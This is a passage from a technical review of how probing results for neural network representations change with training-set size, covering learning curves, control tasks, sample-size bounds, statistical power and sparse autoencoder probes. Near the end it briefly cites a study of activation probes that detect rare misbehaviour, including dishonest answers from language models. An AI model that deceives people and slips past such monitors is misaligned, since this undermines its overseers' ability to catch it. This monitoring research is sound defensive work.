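The VAE went from best to worst as the training set grew. It represents each image with only 8 numbers, learned from the digits themselves, so the probe could probably group similar digits after seeing a few labelled examples. But the compression also seems to discard details that help with unusual handwriting, and more labels cannot restore them. The VAE's final loss is clearly worse than the CIFAR network's, at more than double. Its loss is only 0.03 nats higher than that of the raw pixels, and this difference is less certain because the published averages come without a measure of how much the eight runs varied.

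A researcher who used 60 labelled digits to choose a representation would have chosen the VAE. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a large database of learning curves, includes a test of how often such choices, made on little data, go wrong. The test used successive halving, which tries all the candidates on a small training set, drops the weaker ones and repeats with more data. This method almost always selected the best or second-best learning algorithm from a set whose curves rarely cross, but did much worse on a set whose curves often cross.

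In a more recent probing study, *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) nearly reached a wrong conclusion for this reason. The study examined networks that turn a sentence such as "a person jumps forward" into a few seconds of human movement. These networks start from noise and refine it step by step, with a provisional version of the movement at each step. Ghorbani tried to predict how well balanced the body would be in the final movement, using information available a fifth of the way through the process. One predictor was a single number, the balance computed from the provisional movement. The other was a linear probe on the 512 numbers in one of the network's layers.

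In a pilot with 52 training sentences, the single number explained 83.2 percent of the variation in balance and the layer explained 81.4 percent. With about 200 training sentences, the layer scored 84 and the single number 78. The single number needs hardly any fitting, so its score barely changes with n, while the probe on the layer has 512 weights to learn and overtakes it between 52 and 100 sentences. Ghorbani says the pilot's test set of 12 sentences was too small to settle which predictor was ahead. The larger runs are more conclusive. With 25 training sentences and carefully tuned probes, the single number scored 78 and the layer 62.

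Ghorbani concludes that only a lead that persists as data grows is evidence about the model. This rule favors results at large n, which a researcher interested in how easily a probe can extract a property might not accept. In the parity example, the raw string has the lasting lead, even though most of the work of computing the parity has already been done in the noisy copy.

### Seven sentence encoders at six sizes

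The reversals so far are individual cases, but Eger and colleagues measured how much a whole ranking of encoders changes with n. They compared seven sentence encoders: two that pool word vectors, an untrained LSTM and four trained networks, among them InferSent and BERT. The nine English tasks included predicting a sentence's length, detecting a swapped pair of words and checking whether subject and verb agree. For each task, they trained four kinds of classifier on 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 100,000 sentences and tested them on 10,000.

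To compare two sizes, they computed the rank correlation between the encoders' scores at one size and at the other. For seven encoders without ties it is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 56

where d is the number of places an encoder moves. If nothing moves, ρ is 1. If two neighbours swap, it is 0.96. If one encoder climbs three places and pushes three others down by one, it is 0.79. Eger and colleagues averaged ρ over the nine tasks for every pair of sizes.

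| Classifier | Lowest correlation between two sizes | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with a hidden layer | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Naive Bayes (treats each number in the vector as independent) | 0.17 | 0.63 |

For three of the four classifiers, a typical change of n reorders the encoders about as much as the three-place climb does, and the order changes considerably between the two sizes that agree least. The true agreement is probably somewhat higher than these numbers, because Eger and colleagues counted a correlation as zero when its p-value was above 0.2. With only seven encoders, that excludes any correlation below about 0.55, so a task on which the rankings agreed moderately would add nothing to the average.

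Rank correlations also ignore the size of the gaps, so a swap between two encoders 0.1 points apart counts as much as a swap between two that are 10 points apart. Eger and colleagues report Pearson correlations too, which do depend on the gaps. The averages are similar, from 0.67 for naive Bayes to 0.85 for random forests. The lowest value for the neural network is 0.42, so near-ties are unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

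The least stable sizes were 2,000 and 100,000 (SentEval's standard size), and the most stable were 10,000 and 20,000. But Eger and colleagues defined a size's stability as its average correlation with all six sizes, which favours the middle of the range. If rankings drift gradually as n grows, the rankings at 10,000 and 20,000 will be the most similar to the others just because those sizes lie in the middle. If the experiment had run from 10,000 to a million, 100,000 might have been one of the most stable sizes.

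Eger and colleagues then looked for combinations of classifier and training-set size whose rankings came closest to the ranking with the most support across all combinations. Logistic regression with 10,000 examples did best, followed closely by random forests with 100,000. They call this a region of stability and warn against mistaking it for a "region of truth". The shared ranking isn't necessarily correct, since the settings that agree may have the same bias. The region also depends on which encoders they included. With logistic regression and roughly 10,000 examples, results for Turkish, Russian and Georgian often differed from those for English, which they take as a further challenge to the region of stability.

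The choice of classifier changed the rankings more than n did. Across all pairs of sizes, the average Pearson correlation was 0.64 between logistic regression and random forests, but only 0.20 between logistic regression and naive Bayes. Some of this disagreement also depended on n. Logistic regression and random forests agreed more as their training sets grew, and naive Bayes needed 100,000 examples to agree acceptably with logistic regression.

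### Near-ties and rankings that held

Some reversals are too small to interpret. In Zhang and Bowman's bidirectional language models trained on 15 million and 63 million sentences, layer 2 leads layer 1 on supertags by 0.1 to 0.2 points with all the labelled data and trails by about 1 point with 1 percent of it. In the models trained on 1 million and 5 million sentences, layer 2 leads with all three amounts of labelled data. Zhang and Bowman give one score per trained encoder, and their two random encoders differed by up to 1.1 points on supertags with 1 percent of the labelled data, so these results do not show which layer is better with either 1 percent or all of it. A small test set adds uncertainty too. In *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), 1,024 test examples were too few to confirm that BERT beat GloVe word vectors at predicting tense, but 4,096 were enough.

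Other rankings held at every size tested, including the one behind Zhang and Bowman's main conclusion, that language modelling teaches an encoder more syntax than translation does. The table compares encoders trained on 5 million sentences, using the best layer and the better of the versions with and without attention.

| Training objective | Part of speech: 1% | 10% | 100% | Supertags: 1% | 10% | 100% |
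|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (bidirectional) | 94.0 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 83.0 | 89.6 | 92.6 |
| Translation | 92.9 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 81.2 | 88.9 | 92.2 |
| Skip-thought | 86.0 | 92.1 | 94.3 | 75.1 | 83.7 | 88.6 |
| Autoencoder | 82.6 | 89.6 | 92.1 | 68.7 | 77.9 | 83.7 |

The order is the same in all six columns, but the size of the gaps varies. On supertags, the language model scores 1.8 points higher than the translation encoder with the least labelled data and 0.4 points higher with the most. Researchers who used only the full dataset would have found the right order but might have dismissed the difference as negligible.

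Ghorbani also found that, in one of the motion networks, a probe on a middle layer was better at every training-set size than a probe on the provisional movement at predicting how fast a jumping body would fall. The layer's lead shrank from 11 percentage points of explained variation with 50 training sentences to 7.6 with 100, and was still 7.5 with 186. When the probes predicted balance, the provisional movement was ahead from 50 sentences on, but its lead fell from 6.0 points at 100 sentences to 2.6 at 200, and Ghorbani acknowledges that the layer might catch up with much more data.

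## Comparing at one chosen training-set size

Researchers who report one score per representation must choose a training-set size n, and advice on how to choose it conflicts. Conneau and colleagues favour large training sets because a probe with many weights would score badly if trained on too few examples, which might lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the encoder had discarded the property.

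*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) warns against the opposite mistake of crediting the encoder with a task that a flexible probe has learned from plentiful data.

Using only linear probes does not fully avoid the problem. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*) use earlier theory to argue that if a random network is wide enough, some linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input from it. In their simulation, the inputs encoded points in a square, and linear probes recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from untrained networks about 100 units wide. But the theory guarantees only that such a probe exists. Finding it may take many labelled examples, so probes trained on few examples can still separate trained encoders from random ones.

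### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging keeps the sentences, the vectors and the 45 tags, but gives each distinct word a tag at random. "Brand" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence, whether it is really a noun or a verb. No encoder can have learned these labels in advance, so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and remember that word's tag. One word's tag doesn't help predict another's, so the probe can only guess for words missing from the training set.

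Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's layer 1, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 on the real tags and 92.8 on the random ones, so its selectivity was 4.5. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2, for a selectivity of 26.0. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the linear probe is much worse at memorising the random ones, so Hewitt and Liang regard its accuracy on the real tags as better evidence about the representation.

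Selectivity can also reverse the order of two layers. The table shows the linear probe's results for part of speech, with the control scores calculated from the other two columns. The random encoder is an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's trained layer 0.

| Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random encoder | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
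| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher than layer 2 in accuracy but 5.4 points lower in selectivity. The control scores confirm that words are easier to identify from layer 1, but not that the probe used word identity to gain those 0.6 points. Stanford NLP therefore describes the result as reopening the question of which layer is better.

Both accuracies come from probes trained on the same number of examples, n. Selectivity is therefore the gap between two learning curves at that n, so it depends on n too.

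Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to whatever a probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes language models during step-by-step reasoning. Its control task gives the same random label to every state at a given position in the chain, so a probe can learn the labels only by decoding the position.

The method is less useful when the training and test sets share no words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, omits control tasks because a probe cannot have memorised a label for a word it has never seen. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, control scores on tasks with unseen word sequences were below zero (they measured explained variation, which can be negative), so selectivity was higher than the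 score on the real task. Selectivity was negative for two properties that depend heavily on context, a word's depth in the sentence structure and the length of its grammatical link. But selectivity for both rose steadily as the encoder trained, so a negative value does not mean that the encoder learned nothing relevant.

Conneau and colleagues also made sure that no verb that determines the label in their tense task occurs in both training and test sentences. Other words in the sentence can still reveal the label, because in 95 percent of the test sentences most of the verbs had the same tense as the main verb.

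### Cutting the training set or the probe

Hewitt and Liang expected a probe to need fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a list of words. They therefore cut the probe's training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then to 400, about the same fractions as Zhang and Bowman used. For part-of-speech prediction, this raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. They also tested predicting each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. In the control version, each distinct word always pointed to itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The smaller training sets substantially lowered accuracy on the real head-prediction task. Hewitt and Liang plot these results without giving exact figures.

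Some of the gain in part-of-speech selectivity comes from how the control task works. Four hundred training sentences contain only about 9,500 words, so many test words never occur in them, and the probe cannot learn those words' random tags. Control accuracy therefore falls even if the probe memorises just as well. On the real task, the probe can still predict a new word's tag from its context or from similar words.

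Limiting the probe's size avoids this complication, since the training set stays the same. The table gives results for ELMo's layer 1. A rank-10 linear probe has to compress each vector to 10 numbers before choosing a tag. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
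| Part of speech, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Heads, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Heads, 1,000 hidden units with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

Reducing the probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 points on the random ones. The larger probe evidently had far more capacity than tagging requires. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, but here it slightly lowered selectivity, from 4.5 to 4.1.

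This makes a smaller probe a better first choice than a smaller training set for researchers who want to limit memorisation, at least for part of speech. On heads, limiting memorisation also lowered accuracy. Weight decay reduced the score on the real task by 1.8 points, and the most selective probe, which had no hidden layer, was less accurate than the best networks. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simplest probes cannot extract some information about sentence structure, which is the situation Conneau and colleagues wanted to allow for.

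### Kunz and Kuhlmann's objection

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that restrictions like these have no theoretical basis. The rationale for them is that a probe with few weights or few examples can succeed only if the encoder has already computed most of what the task requires. Guaranteeing this would take a proof that the chosen classifier, trained on the chosen number of examples of these vectors, is too weak to learn the task by itself, and nobody has given one. Kunz and Kuhlmann looked in learning theory for a minimum number of examples and found only rules of thumb for choosing a dataset size. They expect the true minimum to vary widely with the number of classes and the difficulty of the task. Researchers also have not precisely defined the difference between learning a task and extracting structure that is already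 there, so it is unclear what a proof would have to establish.

Researchers have relied on baselines instead, and Kunz and Kuhlmann find these inadequate as well. Under what they call the context-only hypothesis, a probe might use only the identities of the neighbouring words. Control tasks cannot exclude this, because each control label depends on the word alone, and a probe that is poor at memorising words could still benefit from information about their neighbours. BERT's vectors contain that information. From a layer-3 vector, a probe identified the next word 62 percent of the time, out of 8,282 possible words. From layer 0, which processes each word in isolation, probes identified neighbouring words at most 12 percent of the time.

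Kunz and Kuhlmann also tested what happens when the training set shrinks. They used about 5,000 grammatical links from 400 English sentences. The two tasks were to name the type of link between two words and to decide whether one word is the head of the other. Their probe had one hidden layer of 64 units. They trained it on 4,096 examples, then repeatedly halved that number down to 64, with five random seeds and shuffles of the data. They compared BERT's layer 0 with layer 6, its best layer on these tasks.

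Layer 0 was ahead of layer 6 with up to 1,024 training examples on link types and up to 512 on heads, and layer 6 led only with more. If layer 6 encodes grammatical links in an accessible form, its lead should instead grow as examples become scarce. With only one hidden unit, the two layers scored about the same. Scores also varied widely between runs in the most restricted conditions. An informal look at the results suggested that the probe learned the easiest links faster from layer 0, such as the one between "the" and its noun. In layer 0, "the" has a clearer representation that is easier to memorise.

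In Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiments with ELMo, a change that added no information reversed the order of layers 0 and 1 on smaller training sets. Layer 1 initially scored higher at every size. Its vectors have 1,024 numbers and layer 0's have 512, so Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each layer-0 vector to a copy of itself to make the lengths equal. Layer 0 then scored higher with up to 2,048 examples. With all the training data, the copying raised layer 0's score only from 72.7 to 72.9, compared with 85.7 for layer 1. The copied numbers probably let each training update change the probe's output more, which matters most early in training. Kunz and Kuhlmann refer to the same sizes as training examples and as training steps, so the probes with fewer examples may also have had fewer updates. If so, some of the effect of small training sets in their experiments reflects unfinished training.

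Their training sets were also much smaller than the ones they criticise. The largest had 4,096 examples, less than half the number of words in Hewitt and Liang's 400 sentences. In Zhang and Bowman's 1 percent condition, which was about as large as those 400 sentences, the language model's first layer already scored well above its layer 0. The experiments with the smaller training sets show that training data can be restricted too much, but not that 400 sentences is too few for probing part of speech.

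The best reply to the theoretical objection is to claim less, as Stanford NLP does in its careful wording of the probing claim. A researcher can say that this probe, trained on these 512 examples, predicts heads better from layer 0 than from layer 6 without proving that the probe was too weak to learn the task. Kunz and Kuhlmann accept claims of this kind, writing that restricted probes can support conclusions about how easy a task is to learn from the features in a representation. They object to stronger claims that the encoder represents linguistic structure.

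The two layers rank in opposite orders at 512 and 4,096 examples. The reply does not help in choosing between these sizes, and the sizes that Eger and colleagues found most stable do not settle the choice either.

### How many examples a comparison needs

Even a claim about one n can be wrong by chance, because the training and test sets are samples. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu and colleagues propose a way to calculate how much data a comparison needs from a small pilot study. Suppose the pilot finds that two probes differ in accuracy by d. They start from a standard bound in learning theory for a probe with a finite number |F| of possible settings:

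P( |R(f̂) − R(f\*)| > √(2 ln(2|F|/δ) / n) ) < δ

Here f̂ is the probe that does best on the n training examples, f\* is the best possible probe of the same kind, and R is accuracy on new data. The bound limits how far apart the two can be, with a probability of failure below δ, which Zhu and colleagues set to one in a hundred million. If each probe's accuracy is within d/2 of its best possible value, the two representations should stay in the same order with any further data. Setting the square root equal to d/2 and solving for n gives

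n = 8 ln(2|F|/δ) / d²

BERT's vectors have 768 numbers each, so logistic regression on them has 769 weights. Zhu and colleagues assume each weight takes 32 bits and set |F| to 2³² × 769, which gives a recommended size of about 383/d².

This count of possible probes is too low. Each weight can take any of 2³² values independently of the others, so |F| should be (2³²)⁷⁶⁹. The numerator then becomes about 137,000 instead of 383. The published recommendations therefore lack the guarantee that the bound is meant to provide, and the training sets would need to be more than 350 times as large to have it.

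Their main example compares how well BERT and GloVe word vectors averaged over the sentence predict tense. They ran the comparison at five dataset sizes, always with four times as many training sentences as test sentences, and treated each size as a possible pilot study.

| Training sentences | Test sentences | Difference in accuracy (d) | Recommended training sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 0.0344 | 324,563 |
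| 1,024 | 256 | 0.0492 | 158,315 |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 0.0355 | 303,516 |
| 16,384 | 4,096 | 0.0091 | 4,600,037 |
| 65,536 | 16,384 | 0.0320 | 373,513 |

Because the formula divides by d², a small change in the pilot difference d can greatly change the recommended size. A difference of 4.9 points gives about 158,000 sentences, and one of 0.9 points gives about 4.6 million. Zhu and colleagues attribute the outlying value at 4,096 test sentences to runs in which the probe trained badly. The recommendation also depends on the pilot difference being similar to the final one, so it may be far off if the two learning curves cross after the pilot.

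### Statistical power

Zhu and colleagues checked their recommendations by estimating power, the probability that a statistical test detects a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. The test they used, McNemar's test, compares two probes on the same test items and considers only the items that exactly one probe gets right. If probe A alone is right on a items and probe B alone on b items, the statistic is

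χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one classifier is 2 points more accurate than another and the two agree on 90 percent of items. Only the better one is right on 6 percent of items, and only the worse one is right on 4 percent. With 500 test items, the expected counts are 30 and 20, and χ² is 2.0, which is not significant. With 2,000 items, the expected counts are 120 and 80, and χ² is 8.0, which is significant.

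Actual counts vary between test sets, so Card and colleagues estimate power by simulation. They draw thousands of test sets from the assumed percentages, run McNemar's test on each, and count how often the result is significant and in the right direction. Power is about 0.25 with 500 items and nearly 0.8 with 2,000. Low power also inflates the differences that reach significance, which with 500 items would on average be almost twice the true difference.

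Zhu and colleagues had enough power to separate BERT from GloVe with 16,384 training sentences and 4,096 test sentences. The five training sets they recommend are 10 to 280 times as large as that training set and larger than any in the experiment, so they could only infer that these would give enough power.

The recommended sizes were also too large in an easier comparison. Zhu and colleagues damaged a copy of BERT by briefly training it on scrambled text, then compared it with the original at detecting swapped words. The recommendations ranged from 17,000 to 50,000 training sentences, but 1,024 were enough to tell the models apart, with 256 for testing. When Zhu and colleagues compared logistic regression with a small neural network on the same task, even 65,536 training and 16,384 test sentences were too few to distinguish them. The recommendations from the formula went up to 7.8 million,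 which the researchers dismiss as meaningless because the two classifiers may not really differ.

The bound and the power estimate differ so much partly because they answer different questions. The bound concerns the training set, and whether each probe is close enough to its best possible accuracy that more data would not change the order. Power concerns the test set, and whether it is large enough to detect a difference between two probes that have already finished training. For a power of 0.8, a standard approximation gives the number of test items as

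m ≈ 7.85 q / d²

where q is the share of items that exactly one probe gets right. With q = 0.10 and d = 0.02, this gives about 1,960, in line with Card and colleagues' simulation. Both formulas divide by d², but with q = 0.10 the numerator here is 0.785 instead of 383.

The gap between ELMo's layers 1 and 2 is 0.6 points. The two linear probes made errors on 2.8 and 3.4 percent of words, so q is at most 6.2 percent, and by the approximation about 13,500 test words would be enough. This assumes that words are independent samples, but words from the same sentence are not.

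Zhu and colleagues kept the training and test sets in a fixed ratio, so their result does not show that comparing BERT and GloVe requires 16,384 training sentences. With a test set of 4,096, far fewer training sentences might have been enough. They also estimated power by resampling observed results. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from the observed result of a single experiment, because a difference that is large by chance makes the experiment look more powerful than it was.

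### Sampling error at one size

McNemar's test treats the two trained probes as fixed, so it accounts only for variation from the choice of test items. A claim about training sets of size n in general also has to account for variation from the choice of training examples and the probe's random starting weights. Card and colleagues leave this variation out because NLP papers reported too little about it. Researchers can estimate it by drawing several training sets of the same size and repeating the comparison on each. This is most important at small n, where Kunz and Kuhlmann's scores varied most.

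Estimating selectivity takes more data than estimating accuracy, because selectivity combines the errors of two scores. In Zhu and colleagues' bound, the margin of error doubles, so detecting the same difference takes four times as many training examples. Many studies have much less data. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports selectivity for probes of language models with only 80 to 150 test examples for some tasks, and it advises readers not to give much weight to values below 0.05.

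In Zhu and colleagues' largest experiment, logistic regression trained on 65,536 sentences predicted tense about 3.2 percentage points more accurately from BERT's vectors than from GloVe's. If exactly one of the two probes was right on 15 percent of the 16,384 test sentences, the 95 percent margin of error from the test set would be about 0.6 points either way. Variation between training sets would add to this uncertainty. A larger test set would reduce the 0.6-point margin, but the result would still apply only to probes trained on 65,536 sentences.

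## Reporting the whole learning curve

Repeating a comparison at many training-set sizes shows whether its result depends on n. This takes little computation because the encoder processes each sentence only once and every probe reuses the stored vectors. Whitney and colleagues trained probes on handwritten digits at 20 sizes in about a minute, and their much larger part-of-speech experiment took about an hour on one graphics processor.

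### Drawing the curve

The first step is to choose training-set sizes on a logarithmic grid, where each size is a fixed multiple of the one before. When loss approaches its floor as k/(2n), each doubling of n halves the remaining distance, so a logarithmic grid spreads the points over the part of the curve where loss changes, while equal steps put most of them where it is nearly flat. Ten equally spaced sizes up to Zhang and Bowman's 50,000 sentences would start at 5,000, too late to show their random encoder overtaking the autoencoders on part-of-speech tagging. The spacing also limits precision, since doubling the size each time locates a crossing only to within a factor of two.

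At each size, the researcher draws several training samples and trains a probe on each, with new starting weights. With only one sample per size, two close curves can cross several times by chance. Every representation should get the same samples. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which compares ways of re-encoding a language model's representations, uses five draws at each of seven sizes and subtracts one method's accuracy from another's within each draw before averaging. An unrepresentative draw tends to lower both scores, so the subtraction removes much of its effect. But the spread between draws becomes misleadingly small at the largest sizes, because large samples from one dataset overlap. Two random samples of 30,000 from a pool of 50,000 share about 18,000 examples.

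The third step is to retune the probe's regularisation, such as the penalty on large weights, at every training-set size. A probe with more weights than examples usually needs a strong penalty, but the same penalty can reduce its accuracy when data is plentiful. Keeping a weak penalty throughout may therefore make long vectors look worse than they are at small n, while keeping a strong one can make the curve level off early, so that a limit of the probe looks like a limit of the representation.

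The validation examples used to tune a probe should be taken from its n labelled examples. A probe trained on 10 labelled examples and tuned on another 1,000 has used 1,010 labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried ten settings per probing method and chose among them differently depending on n. Above 128 examples, they set aside a fifth for validation. From 13 to 128, they divided the examples into six parts and validated on each in turn, and from 4 to 12, they held out two examples at a time. With two or three, they could only pick the setting that scored best on the training examples.

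Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, deliberately kept the probe settings at their defaults in their main results. They study probes for rare misbehaviour by language models, where someone with three known cases cannot spare one for validation. Their curves are realistic for that use, but a low score at small n may mean only that the default settings were a poor fit for the representation.

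Training length also needs attention, because a probe that makes a fixed number of passes over its data gets fewer updates when n is small. Whitney and colleagues avoided this in their digit experiment by using the same number of updates at every training-set size.

The test set should stay the same at every training-set size. Zhu and colleagues shrank their test sets along with their training sets, so a curve drawn from their results would be very noisy at the smallest sizes. A fixed test set still has sampling error, which the spread between training samples does not include.

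Finally, the researcher plots the mean and spread for every representation and baseline. Baselines need full curves too, because a single horizontal line would hide the training-set size at which an encoder overtakes them.

### Reading the curve

The curve's height at small n reflects how well the probe performs before it has learned much from the labels, and the slope reflects how much it gains from additional labels. A steep slope is not a merit in itself, because a representation that starts badly, like Zhang and Bowman's random encoder, has more room to improve.

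When two curves cross, the spread determines how seriously to take the crossing. If the paired differences are clearly positive at one training-set size and clearly negative at a larger one, the order has changed somewhere in between. If they are close to zero over a wide range of sizes, the two representations are about equally good there, and the exact crossing point means little.

Claims about the final order depend on whether the curves have flattened. If more data never raises the expected loss, the curve that is lower at the largest n can only stay level or fall further, so it will stay lower if the higher curve has stopped falling. If the higher curve is still falling, the measurements so far don't show whether it will level off above the other or pass below it.

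Extrapolating learning curves rarely establishes which representation would have the lower loss with more data. Suppose representation A has levelled off at a loss of 0.10, while B has losses of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.23 at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples. B's second drop is 0.7 times its first. If each further doubling shrinks the drop by the same factor, B's loss will level off at 0.23 − 0.07 × 0.7/0.3, or about 0.07, which is below A's. But if B's last measurement had been 0.24, the factor would be 0.6 and its loss would level off at 0.15, which is above A's. An error of 0.01 in one measurement can therefore change which representation is predicted to do better.

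A learning curve that looks flat may still fall with more training data. In the parity example, the loss on the raw string barely changes at first, then drops almost to zero within a few more examples. Such drops may be uncommon in linguistic tasks, but a claim that a curve has flattened should still be reported with the range of training-set sizes tested.

### Learning speed as evidence

Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, argue that the early part of the curve shows how quickly a model adapts, which final accuracy does not. They define general linguistic intelligence as the ability to reuse earlier knowledge of a language to adapt quickly to new tasks. They say that a model that reaches 90 percent accuracy after a hundred examples and never improves is arguably a better learner than one that needs a million examples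 to reach 90 percent and levels off at 92.

The models of the time did poorly by this standard. Systems built on BERT and ELMo needed about 40,000 training examples to approach their final scores on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. BERT scored higher than ELMo on both and levelled off with fewer examples.

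In a further experiment, Yogatama and colleagues trained BERT on other question-answering datasets and related tasks before training it on SQuAD. The earlier training made much more difference at the start of the learning curve than at the end. The final F1 score rose only from 86.5 to 87.1, but BERT already scored 62.9 before it had seen any SQuAD examples. They attribute much of this early advantage to the output layer, which had learned from the other datasets how to pick an answer out of a passage. A high score at small n can therefore come from the classifier as well as from the representation. In these experiments, unlike in probing, BERT's own weights also changed during training, so each point on its curve comes from a different set of representations.

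In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) apply the argument in a setting closer to probing. They tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa on eight reasoning tasks. Six are fill-in-the-blank, such as choosing "younger" or "older" to complete a sentence comparing a 21-year-old with a 35-year-old. For these, the encoder stayed fixed, and training adjusted only the small network that turns its vectors into word predictions. Unlike a new probe, that network had already been trained with the encoder, so the curve could start at n = 0. For the other two tasks, they also fine-tuned the encoder.

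They mostly used 62, 125, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, with several random seeds at each size. They summarise each curve by its highest accuracy and by a weighted score (WS), an average whose weights decrease linearly from the smallest size to the largest. The extra weight on small sizes is meant to show what the model had encoded before training on the task.

A control experiment removed the language, reducing the age sentence to the two numbers and the blank and replacing the answers with the nonsense words "blah" and "ya". If accuracy does not drop, the model probably learned the task from the new examples. The effect is measured as the loss of accuracy averaged over the curve, with the same weights as in WS. A second baseline replaced the encoder with GloVe word vectors, which carry no information about context. The table gives results for two of the tasks. BERT-WWM is a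 version of BERT trained to predict whole missing words.

| Task and model | Accuracy at n = 0 | WS | Highest accuracy | Loss without language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages, RoBERTa-Large | 98 | 98 | 100 | 51 |
| Ages, BERT-WWM | 70 | 82 | 100 | 15 |
| Ages, word vectors | 49 | 58 | 79 | 0 |
| Always-Never, RoBERTa-Large | 14 | 44 | 55 | 5 |
| Always-Never, BERT-WWM | 10 | 46 | 57 | 3 |
| Always-Never, word vectors | 20 | 46 | 56 | 2 |

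When comparing ages, both language models reached 100 percent accuracy, so a researcher who looked only at the best score would have called them equal. The learning curve shows a difference: RoBERTa-Large could do the task before seeing any training examples, while BERT-WWM learned much of it from them. The test ages did not overlap with the training ages, so the models could not have memorised the answers for particular numbers. But RoBERTa-Large had not learned to compare numbers in general. When the sentence described years of birth and the numbers were typical ages, its accuracy without training was 12 percent.

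The Always-Never task asks how often a statement such as "rhinoceros have fur" is true, with five answers from "never" to "always". BERT-WWM's accuracy climbed to 57 percent, well above the 35.5 percent from always giving the most common answer. But the word vectors did equally well, so this score is weak evidence of knowledge in BERT-WWM's representations. The word vectors also beat RoBERTa-Large consistently along the curve, so RoBERTa-Large had no advantage even at small n. Talmor and colleagues conclude that the models learned this task mostly from the training examples. In their closing summary, they nevertheless list it among RoBERTa-Large's successes, though they probably meant the age task.

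### Sparse autoencoders with few labels

Kantamneni and colleagues used learning curves to test whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help probes when n is small. An SAE is a second network that re-encodes a representation as a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a concept people can recognise. If it does, a probe might need only a few latents, and therefore few labelled examples.

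They collected 113 datasets for yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline made the front page or whether a machine wrote a text. The representations came from Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, and the SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. For each SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes in the training examples, then fitted a logistic regression on those latents. They used 20 training-set sizes, spaced logarithmically from 2 to 1,024 examples.

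They measured AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. At each training-set size, they picked the best of five ordinary methods by validation score and recorded its AUC on the test set. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the candidates. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average AUC across datasets at any of the 20 sizes. With full training sets, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average AUC was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

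At the smallest sizes, this procedure tests the choice of probe as much as the representation, because validation scores from so few examples are unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues had also narrowed down the SAEs using results with 1,024 examples, and the SAEs they kept may not be the best ones for ten examples. But they report that SAE probes did worse on average than plain logistic regression even in a direct comparison, so the selection procedure alone does not explain the result.

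Two papers from 2026 report consistent results where labels are plentiful. *SynthSAEBench* uses artificial representations whose underlying features are known. Its linear probes, trained on about 1.6 million examples, reached a mean F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* reran the task of Kantamneni and colleagues on eight datasets and found a tie at 92.21. A different way of computing sparse codes scored 92.38, a lead too small to be strong evidence.

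Tyagi and Heimersheim examined scarcity in only one class, as is usual when the behaviour of interest is rare. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had the same few positive examples and many negative ones. For spam detection, the extra negatives raised AUC by an average of 0.045 with 1 to 10 positives, but gave no average gain with 50 to 150. (The averages cover the five best types of probe.) For detecting dishonest answers, the gain in AUC fell from 0.055 to 0.007. But the share of dishonest answers caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate improved by 0.034 at the smaller sizes and 0.041 at the larger ones. A researcher could therefore report that the benefit nearly disappears or that it persists, depending on which measure they plot.

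### Choosing a weighting

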